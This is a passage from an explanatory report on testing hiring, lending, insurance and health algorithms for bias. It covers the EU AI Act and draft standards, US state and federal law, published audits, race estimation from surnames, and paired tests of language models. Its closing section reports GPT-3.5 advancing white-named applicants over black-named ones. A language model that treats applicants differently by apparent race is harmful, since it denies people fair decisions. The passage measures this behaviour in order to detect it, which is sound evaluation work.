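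Before selling the tool, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For hiring, credit and most other uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from the network of European equality bodies, describes self-assessment as the main way providers will assess AI systems that put fundamental rights at risk.

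Notified bodies have two main roles. They assess AI in products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, and they assess some biometric systems, including remote facial recognition. A biometrics provider must use a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards, in which case it may assess its own system. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce outside checking of biometrics.

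The EU AI Act's high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to a timetable from ACPR (2026), France's banking and insurance supervisor, the Annex III duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 to amend the Act. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Unfinished standards were a major reason for the delay.

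### The European draft on bias

The most important of these standards for bias testing is prEN 18283, where "prEN" marks a provisional European standard. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for it. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters aimed to send the text to the Commission by 15 June, before public comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed it as under development. The committee opened it for comment in October, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a draft standard dated November. At the end of 2026 it was a public draft with no legal effect.

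The remaining steps might take about as long as they did for EN 18286, another JTC 21 standard, which covers quality management. ETUC reported that it failed its first vote after a consultation that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The committee revised and published it by July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, making it the first harmonised standard under the Act. If the bias standard takes as long after its own consultation, the Commission might cite it in autumn 2027, only weeks before the duties for hiring tools begin. A second round of revisions could easily delay the citation past that date.

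Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, writes that the October draft requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics protected by Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, the provider must choose a measure and justify the choice. It must also fix its error tolerances before testing, and record all of this in the system's bias profile, which is part of the technical documentation. According to the draft, a provider cannot optimise every measure at once.

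This is stricter than most earlier documents in two ways. The provider must set its tolerances before testing, so it cannot see a gap of eight points and then decide that ten is acceptable. It must also show that its system is acceptable, so too little data should count against it, much as it would under the tolerance band described earlier. A system can fail such a test, but a provider can make failure very unlikely by setting generous tolerances at the outset and writing a plausible justification for them.

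The draft also has gaps. It requires providers to test the data and the system's outputs but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. In the hospital example, the provider would have to test the scores, but testing the ten interview invitations, which are what applicants care about, would be optional. The scope is also weak, because DIN's summary refers to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" (the deployer is the organisation that uses the system). A company could try to argue that a preference for unbroken careers is part of its specification and therefore outside the standard, even though it disadvantages women. A bias standard shouldn't leave room for this argument, even though discrimination law would still apply to the company.

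The companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, takes the same approach. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Greek standards body ELOT.

### Who should decide questions of rights

Whether a hiring tool should equalise selection rates or error rates is partly a political question. Davis and Schmidt argue that the AI Act "outsources" such questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They accept that standards let legislators keep the law general while specialists fill in the details and update them as the technology changes. But a standards committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to answer the hard questions by itself, and if it waits for companies and civil society to agree, they may never do so. Its standard may also be too vague to guide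 anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, filed a related complaint with the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It said that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and that the public had an overriding interest in knowing who was writing rules with legal effects on fundamental rights. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the committee's experts, require consultants to disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The group had requested the affiliations in May, and the Commission answered in late August that it held no documents showing them.

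In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus, and said it was "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". However, it writes the request that starts the work, and seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. It also reviews each finished standard and can refuse to cite it. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then withdraw the reference. In an earlier answer to the group, the European Commission (2025) said that rights and consumer organisations, including Equinet and ETUC, were taking part in far greater numbers than was usual for product-safety rules.

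The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of standards was meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

That outcome addresses the complaint about procedure better than the complaint about rights. The Commission can reject a standard that contradicts the Act, but the Act does not specify which fairness measure a hiring tool must satisfy, so a standard cannot contradict it on that point. If prEN 18283 keeps its present form, the committee won't specify a measure either, and each provider will choose its own.

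Napolitano's main objection is that outsiders will not see how providers decide. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant cannot look up the measure or the tolerance. She gives the example of Facebook's job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France, women made up 93% of the people shown an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those shown one for mechanics, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. The French equality regulator found the system discriminatory in October 2025. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the finding and said that it tried to reach the people most interested. The case began only because an outside group investigated. Requiring providers to publish a summary of the bias profile would make such investigations much easier without revealing a model's code.

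### Colorado's duty of care and its repeal

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to test algorithms for bias before using them. Colorado tried to introduce something close to one with Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The bill covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, describing the system's purpose and data, the risk of discrimination and the measures they used to evaluate performance.

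The act set no pass mark. A company accused of a violation had a defence if it had found and fixed the problem itself and otherwise followed a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's risk management framework. Here too, following a careful process could protect a company whose results were poor.

In his signing letter, Polis objected that the act regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, and worried that a complicated state regime would burden developers. Technology companies and business groups complained about cost and vague definitions. In December 2025, President Trump singled out Colorado's act in an executive order on state AI laws and warned that the act might force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups.

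Consumer and labour groups defended the act, arguing that people rarely know when an algorithm has turned them down, or why, so somebody with access to the system has to look for discrimination. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then repealed the act in May 2026, before it had applied. The narrower law that replaced it drops the duty of care and the impact assessments and relies mainly on notices and explanations for the people affected.

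The "false results" objection has some basis, because when base rates differ, a developer can equalise selection rates only by departing from the model's predictions. But the Colorado act required reasonable care, which is much less than equal rates. The defenders' argument is stronger, and the replacement does not fully address it. A woman can learn from a notice that software helped to reject her, but she would need data on many applicants to learn that it rejects women more often than men.

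### A numerical test for insurers

Colorado's insurance regulator has drafted numerical standards for bias testing. A 2021 law, Senate Bill 21-169, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms based on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. The state's Division of Insurance began with a governance rule for life insurers, in force since November 2023, which mostly concerns policies and documentation. It published a draft rule on quantitative testing in September 2023.

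Insurers generally don't collect applicants' race or ethnicity, so under the draft a life insurer would estimate it from first name, surname and address. It would then compare approval rates and premiums between groups, allowing for factors such as age and the type of policy. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or of 5% in the price of cover, would trigger a second round of tests to find out which outside data contributed to it.

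Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of otherwise similar black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.93, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the six-point gap exceeds the Colorado draft's five-point threshold and would trigger further testing if it were statistically significant. The five-point threshold is as arbitrary as 0.8, but the insurer doesn't choose it, and exceeding it leads to an investigation rather than an automatic finding of discrimination. The test's main technical weakness is that it relies on estimates of race, which are wrong for many individuals and can distort the measured gap.

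### California's rules and the federal retreat

California encourages bias testing but does not require it. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply existing employment-discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. When someone brings a claim, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they showed and what the employer did about it. An employer that found an impact ratio of 0.6 and kept using the tool anyway might be worse off than if it had never tested, but an employer that never tested cannot cite testing in its defence. From January 2027, separate rules from California's privacy agency will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, to give notice beforehand and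 explain how the technology works. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools but, like California, sets no pass mark.

The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact laws and regulations. The EEOC then moved to close, by the end of September, its pending charges based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funds. In its memorandum of June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel challenged the 1978 guidelines on constitutional grounds. Such memoranda guide the executive branch but do not bind courts, and in 1991 Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. An employer therefore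 faces much less risk from federal agencies than it did in 2024, but about the same risk from private lawsuits.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most prominent of those lawsuits. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs after applying through hiring software made by Workday. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it did not make hiring decisions and that its customers controlled the process.

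In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, dismissed the claims that Workday had intentionally discriminated but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She reasoned that employers had delegated part of their traditional role of screening applicants to Workday, which could make the company their "agent" and directly liable under discrimination law. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. That group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that customers using its software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

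Neither ruling found that Workday's tools discriminate, but the rulings change the legal position of vendors, who had often assumed that only the employer could be sued over a hiring decision. A vendor that may have to defend its scores in court has a reason to test them for bias on every characteristic the law protects, including age, which New York City's bias audits leave out.

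## Choosing the outcome, the unit and the data to test

Before calculating any ratio, a tester has to decide which outcome to measure, whether to combine results from different jobs, which stage of the process to examine and whose records to use. Any of these decisions can determine whether a tool passes.

### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, such as a dedicated team of nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital, using the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white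 patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The tool did not use race. It predicted what each patient's care would cost over the year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who tested the tool's calibration against cost would have passed it.

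But the programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so a tool that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several explanations for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat black patients.

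To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the black patient just below it, and swapped them if the black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among those automatically identified for the programme, the share of black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is a simulated estimate based on one hospital's records. The count of conditions is also imperfect, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates their illness.

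The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same patients and inputs, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
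| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could defend any of these outcomes, yet the share of black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. Even with the last outcome, the share is far below 46.5%, probably because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model can only predict.

Doctors' review of the scores made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores. Chance could easily account for the gap.

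The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Predicting cost made some sense, since one aim of the programme was to save money. An auditor therefore has to find out what the buyer wants the score for and test it against that purpose. For the résumé tool, the hospital group could check whether recommended clerks make fewer billing errors, as well as whether they stay a year. Supervisors' ratings are another possible outcome, but a biased supervisor would make a biased tool look accurate. Where no outcome is clearly right, the auditor should test several and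 report any disagreement between the results.

### One job or all jobs together

Suppose an employer uses a tool to fill two jobs, and 500 members of group A and 500 members of group B apply for each.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71 for A |
| Job 2 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 for B |
| Both jobs | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 1.0 |

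The combined ratio is perfect, although each job fails the four-fifths rule. Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist within any job. If 800 members of A and 200 of B apply for a job that selects 60% of each group, while 200 of A and 800 of B apply for one that selects 20% of each, the combined rates are 52% and 28%. The ratio is 0.54, even though each job selects both groups at the same rate.

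Bommasani and colleagues found the first problem in real hiring data. The vendor pymetrics had applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model scored applicants between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

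With all positions combined, the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

Testing each position separately gave much worse results. After correction for the number of tests, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on black applicants to test (10.6%) had an adverse impact on them. Those positions received 26% of black applicants' applications, and 31% of black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.3%) had an adverse impact, and they received 15% of Asian applicants' applications. If the tools for these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most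 successful one, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from black people and 29,300 more from Asian people. The positions with an adverse impact on black women received 44% of black women's applications.

Grouping similar jobs hid most of this adverse impact. For example, the ratio for black applicants across business and finance positions was 0.83, although about 14% of those positions had an adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with a ratio below 0.8.

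Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should test each position separately, because the federal guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job. They give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Its overall selection rates for men and women could be equal even though its tools discriminate in both jobs.

About 60% of applicants in the study have no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result. But applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't, so the ratios could be too high or too low. Comparing each group with the group that did best in a position also tends to lower the ratios slightly, since a group sometimes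 comes first partly by luck.

The results also do not show that any employer broke the law. Many applicants lived outside the United States. The researchers could not tell who would have done the jobs well, whether a less discriminatory model was available, or how employers used the recommendations. They studied only one vendor, and its games may produce different results from résumé screening.

Testing each job separately makes real differences harder to detect because the samples are smaller. An auditor can reasonably combine data from two branches of a company that use the same model and cut-off to fill the same job. Combining data on clerks and engineers is much harder to justify. A good audit report would give the figures for each job alongside the total, and list the jobs that had too few applicants to test.

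### Applicants who fail everywhere

The same study also used the applicant as its unit. Bommasani and colleagues call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. One possible result is what they call "systemic rejection", in which every employer rejects the same person. If two employers reject 40% and 50% of applicants independently, 20% of people who apply to both will be rejected by both. If their models score the same traits highly, up to 40% could be. An audit of either employer alone would not reveal the difference.

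Pymetrics stored applicants' game results for reuse, and anyone who applied again within 330 days could not replay the games. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company. The researchers compared the share of people rejected from every position they applied to with the share expected if the decisions were independent. The actual share was higher however many positions people applied to. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. That is only about 20 people, but the pattern across the whole data set was far too strong to be chance.

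For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what would be expected if the decisions were independent. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers instead of a tool's recommendations.

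The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every kind of job. In a simulation limited to jobs related to those each person had applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

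### Which stage to measure

Hiring usually has several stages, and small differences can build up across them. If women pass a search, a shortlist and an interview at 90% of men's rate, each stage has an impact ratio of 0.9, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.73. A later stage can also offset a disparity from an earlier one, so the final figures look equal even though one stage is biased.

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process that Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, uses to connect job seekers with employers. An agency analyst turns an employer's vacancy into search terms and filters, runs the search on TalentClue, a commercial platform, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. The audit divided this process into seven stages, from the arrival of the vacancy to the employer's choice. It used about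 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
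| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

The middle salary band falls just below 0.8 and the top band just above it, but women were at a disadvantage in both. The agency also matched women with lower-paid vacancies, with minimum salaries averaging €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women's vacancies paid less than men's in 15 of 20 sectors.

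The audit can't show what caused these gaps. The agency kept no record of analysts' search terms or reasons for rejecting people, and neither it nor the auditor could see how TalentClue ranked profiles. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they used these filters. The data contain no qualifications or work experience, and 24% of records don't give the candidate's gender.

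The exact figures may also be unreliable. The agency doesn't systematically track what happens after it sends a shortlist, so the reassuring hiring figure may be incomplete. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.9%, higher than in any of the three salary bands, which implies that many records are missing from the salary comparison. The same candidate can also appear in many records, so significance tests that treat each record as a separate person overstate the certainty of the results. These problems don't explain away the shortlisting gaps, but a difference between 0.79 and 0.83 shouldn't carry much weight.

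The result also depends on the period tested. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink any gap measured in points. But the impact ratio also improved, from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9, assuming similar numbers of men and women. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have failed the agency in 2017 and passed it in 2022. Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations should monitor their systems continuously as well as audit them periodically. Her firm, Eticas, sells audits, but the figures support her recommendation.

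### Old records, new volunteers and invented people

Most bias tests use historical data, such as applications from past years. These records are cheap and plentiful, and they describe real people, but they leave out anyone the old process never reached. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but the agency's records contain nobody in that age group. The agency may have failed to register older workers, or somebody may have removed them from the data. Either way, an auditor cannot calculate a selection rate for a group missing from the data. A sensible first step is to compare the data with the population the tool is meant to serve, as the Barcelona audit did using labour-force statistics.

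A tester can instead collect data for the purpose. The company behind the résumé tool could pay 500 men and 500 women with clerical experience to submit résumés and state their sex, ethnicity and age. It could also recruit extra people from small groups, since ordinary applications might never include enough of them. But this costs more, and paid volunteers may write their résumés with less care than people who need a job. If few people from a group volunteer, those who do may also be unrepresentative of it.

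Synthetic data consist of artificial records. A tester can create thousands of résumés with any combination of characteristics, and these are particularly useful for paired tests. Synthetic data also avoid exposing anyone's private information. Obermeyer and colleagues published a synthetic version of their data because the law prevented them from releasing real patients' records.

Synthetic records contain only the patterns that somebody put into them or that a program copied from real data. If the invented women have career breaks as rarely as the invented men, the test won't reveal that the tool penalises career breaks. Synthetic data can show how a tool responds to particular inputs, but they can't establish the selection rates of a real group of applicants unless they accurately imitate that group. A tester needs real data to check whether they do.

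### Estimating race from surname and address

Historical records often don't state a person's race. US lenders, insurers and researchers commonly estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two sets of census figures. The first is the racial make-up of the area where the person lives. The second is how common the person's surname is within each racial group. As *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that someone with surname $s$ in area $g$ belongs to race $r$:

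$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(s\mid r)\,P(r\mid g)}{\sum_{r'}P(s\mid r')\,P(r'\mid g)}$$

Suppose an area is 30% black and 70% white, and a surname belongs to six in every 1,000 black people and two in every 1,000 white people (these figures are invented). The calculation has three steps:

1. For black residents, multiply 0.30 by 0.006 to get 0.0018.
2. For white residents, multiply 0.70 by 0.002 to get 0.0014.
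3. Divide 0.0018 by the total, 0.0032, to get 0.56.

The person has a 56% chance of being black. In an area that is 5% black, someone with the same surname would have a 14% chance. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), a paper on estimating the race of LinkedIn members, describes a variant that adds first names. The variant uses the same three inputs (first name, surname and area) as Colorado's draft test for life insurers.

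An auditor can assign each person to their most likely group, or count the first person above as 0.56 of a black applicant and 0.44 of a white one. With the second method, a group's selection rate is the sum of the selected applicants' probabilities of belonging to that group, divided by the same sum for all applicants.

The estimates are often wrong for individuals. In Florida voter records, BISG assigned 15.1% of people to the wrong group and missed 99% of those in the "Other" category, according to *STRATA* (2025). Some errors come from the census, which often undercounts minorities and leaves rarer surnames out of its tables.

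BISG also assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows how this can fail. An Asian person called Gupta is more likely than other Asian people to live in the eastern United States and have a higher income, whereas knowing that a white person is called Smith reveals almost nothing about where they live. The method in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) reduces the resulting error by adding voter records that show where each surname is common.

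Errors in individual labels also distort the comparison between groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 1,000 black applicants and 80% of 1,000 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If BISG mislabels a random fifth of each group as the other, the people it labels black are 800 black applicants, 480 of them approved, and 200 white applicants, 160 of them approved. Their approval rate is 64%. By the same arithmetic, the rate for people labelled white is 76%. The measured ratio is 0.84, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule only because of the errors.

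Errors that aren't random can instead exaggerate the gap. BISG is especially likely to mislabel black people who live in mostly white areas. If those people are richer than other black applicants and the lender approves them more often, removing them from the black group lowers that group's measured approval rate. *STRATA* cites evidence that such errors distorted measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%. It also cites research showing that higher overall accuracy doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the distortion depends on which people the method mislabels.

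Counting people in fractions avoids forcing each person into one group. However, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* shows that the result is biased unless race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. This condition fails if a lender treats a black Smith worse than a white Smith on the same street, which is the kind of treatment an auditor is looking for. BISG is therefore better for deciding where to investigate than for certifying that a lender has passed.

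### How far missing labels can move the result

An auditor who doesn't want to guess anyone's group can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose a group has $n$ known members, of whom the tool selected $x$. The tool also selected $u_1$ people whose group is unknown, and rejected $u_0$. The group's selection rate must then lie between

$$\frac{x}{n+u_0}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{x+u_1}{n+u_1}.$$

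In the worst case, every unlabelled applicant the tool rejected belongs to the group, and in the best case, every unlabelled applicant it selected does. These limits are tighter than those of Gerchick and colleagues because an auditor with the full records knows how many unlabelled applicants the tool selected.

Suppose a tool selected 100 of 200 black applicants and 120 of 200 white applicants, a ratio of 0.83. Another 40 applicants, all either black or white, did not state their race. The tool selected 22 of them and rejected 18. In the worst case for black applicants, all 18 rejected people were black and all 22 selected people were white. The rates are then 100/218 (46%) and 142/222 (64%), a ratio of 0.72. If the 22 selected people were black and the 18 rejected people were white, both rates are about 55% and the ratio is almost exactly 1. The auditor can't tell whether the tool meets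 the four-fifths rule, although only 9% of applicants are unlabelled.

When 600 applicants are unlabelled, about the same share as at pymetrics, the bounds are nearly useless. If the tool selected 330 of those 600, the selection rate for black applicants could be from a quarter of the white rate to more than three times the white rate.

The auditor can narrow the range by adding assumptions. Suppose half of the 600 are black, and each group's selection rate among the unlabelled is within five points of its rate among people who stated their race. The rate would then be between 45% and 55% for unlabelled black applicants, and between 55% and 65% for unlabelled white applicants. Since the tool selected 330 of the 600, the overall ratio must be between 0.75 and 0.93. However, the auditor cannot check these assumptions with the same records. It would be better to contact a random sample of the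 600 and persuade most of them to state their race. Many of the published audits that New York City requires by law also have missing data.

### Sensitive data under Article 4a

BISG depends on detailed US census tables by race, which many European countries don't have. A European company could ask applicants for their ethnicity directly, but EU data-protection law generally forbids it from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so it is easier to test for bias by sex than by ethnicity.

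The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with one that also covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems and models. Its preamble describes bias detection as a substantial public interest and gives the example of tools that score applications for permits and licences. Such tools can prevent people from getting public services even when they don't count as high-risk. Providers can use the exception to prepare before their high-risk duties begin.

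Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, a company may process sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
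- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

For deployers and for systems that aren't high-risk, the article permits testing but doesn't require it.

The EU's data-protection authorities supported the idea with reservations. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted that using sensitive data creates risks for the people in the test, but added that a biased system could pose a wider risk once in use. The Commission's proposal had required only that the processing be "necessary", and the two bodies asked for the stricter wording that the final text contains. For systems that are not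 high-risk, they also wanted to limit the exception to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm.

Privacy campaigners still object. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the European Digital Rights network (EDRi) and groups including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, warns that the article could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It argues that pseudonymisation gives weak protection because AI tools can easily identify people from the remaining details. It also points out that regulators will find it harder to spot misuse in systems outside the high-risk category, since most of the AI Act's duties don't apply to them.

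The concern about identification is reasonable, because a file that lists someone's age, postcode, employers and ethnicity may identify that person without a name. But a company that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity can't reliably tell whether its tool rejects one ethnic group more often. Estimating ethnicity from names isn't obviously better for privacy, because it involves guessing a sensitive characteristic of people who never agreed to it. The objection is strongest for systems outside the high-risk category, where a company could collect sensitive data in the name of fairness with little supervision.

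The conditions may also make outside audits harder. If an audit firm counts as another party, the hospital group could not send it a file of applicants' ethnicities. The firm might have to give the group a program to run on the group's computers, and then work from the totals it produces. The group would also have to delete the data after correcting any bias, so a second auditor could not repeat the test.

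## Paired tests of language models

The tests described so far suit a tool that does one job, such as scoring applicants for a particular position. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed task. One customer may use it to screen nurses' résumés and another to suggest salaries. Each customer has different applicants, writes its own instructions and sets its own threshold, so before release the developer has no group of applicants for whom to calculate a selection rate.

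In a paired test, the tester invents applicants who differ only in their name or a stated trait. The tester doesn't need to know who would have done the job well, because two otherwise identical applicants deserve the same answer. But the method detects only disparate treatment, so it will miss the harm to women from a model that marks down every applicant with a career break. The result also holds only for the cases and instructions the tester tried.

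### The steps of a paired test

The tester begins by writing scenarios. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) studied Anthropic's Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model propose 96 kinds of decision and write a template for each, with blanks for age, race and gender. They kept 70, including loans, work visas, parole and job offers. They meant "yes" to be the good outcome for the person in every scenario, so that they could combine the results.

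Two scenarios broke that rule, according to *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). One asked whether to suspend someone's account permanently. In such a scenario, a bias against a group counts as a bias in its favour. Human raters had checked the quality of only 29 of the 70 scenarios.

Next, the tester fills in the blanks. Tamkin and colleagues used nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, for 135 versions of each scenario and 9,450 questions in all. In a second set, they stated the age but indicated race and gender through a name.

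The tester then collects the model's answers. A language model normally picks each word at random according to its calculated probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently on another try. Tamkin and colleagues read the probability of "yes" directly. If the developer doesn't reveal this probability, the tester can ask each question many times and count the answers. Many researchers instead set the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word. This takes fewer queries but can hide a bias. If changing the name lowers the probability of "yes" from 80% to 60%, the model will still answer "yes" with either name.

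The fourth step is to estimate the effect and its uncertainty. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of black or white Americans. In $b=953$ pairs the model advanced only the white-named applicant, and in $c=443$ only the black-named one. The other pairs don't affect the gap. With $n$ pairs in total,

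$$\text{gap}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

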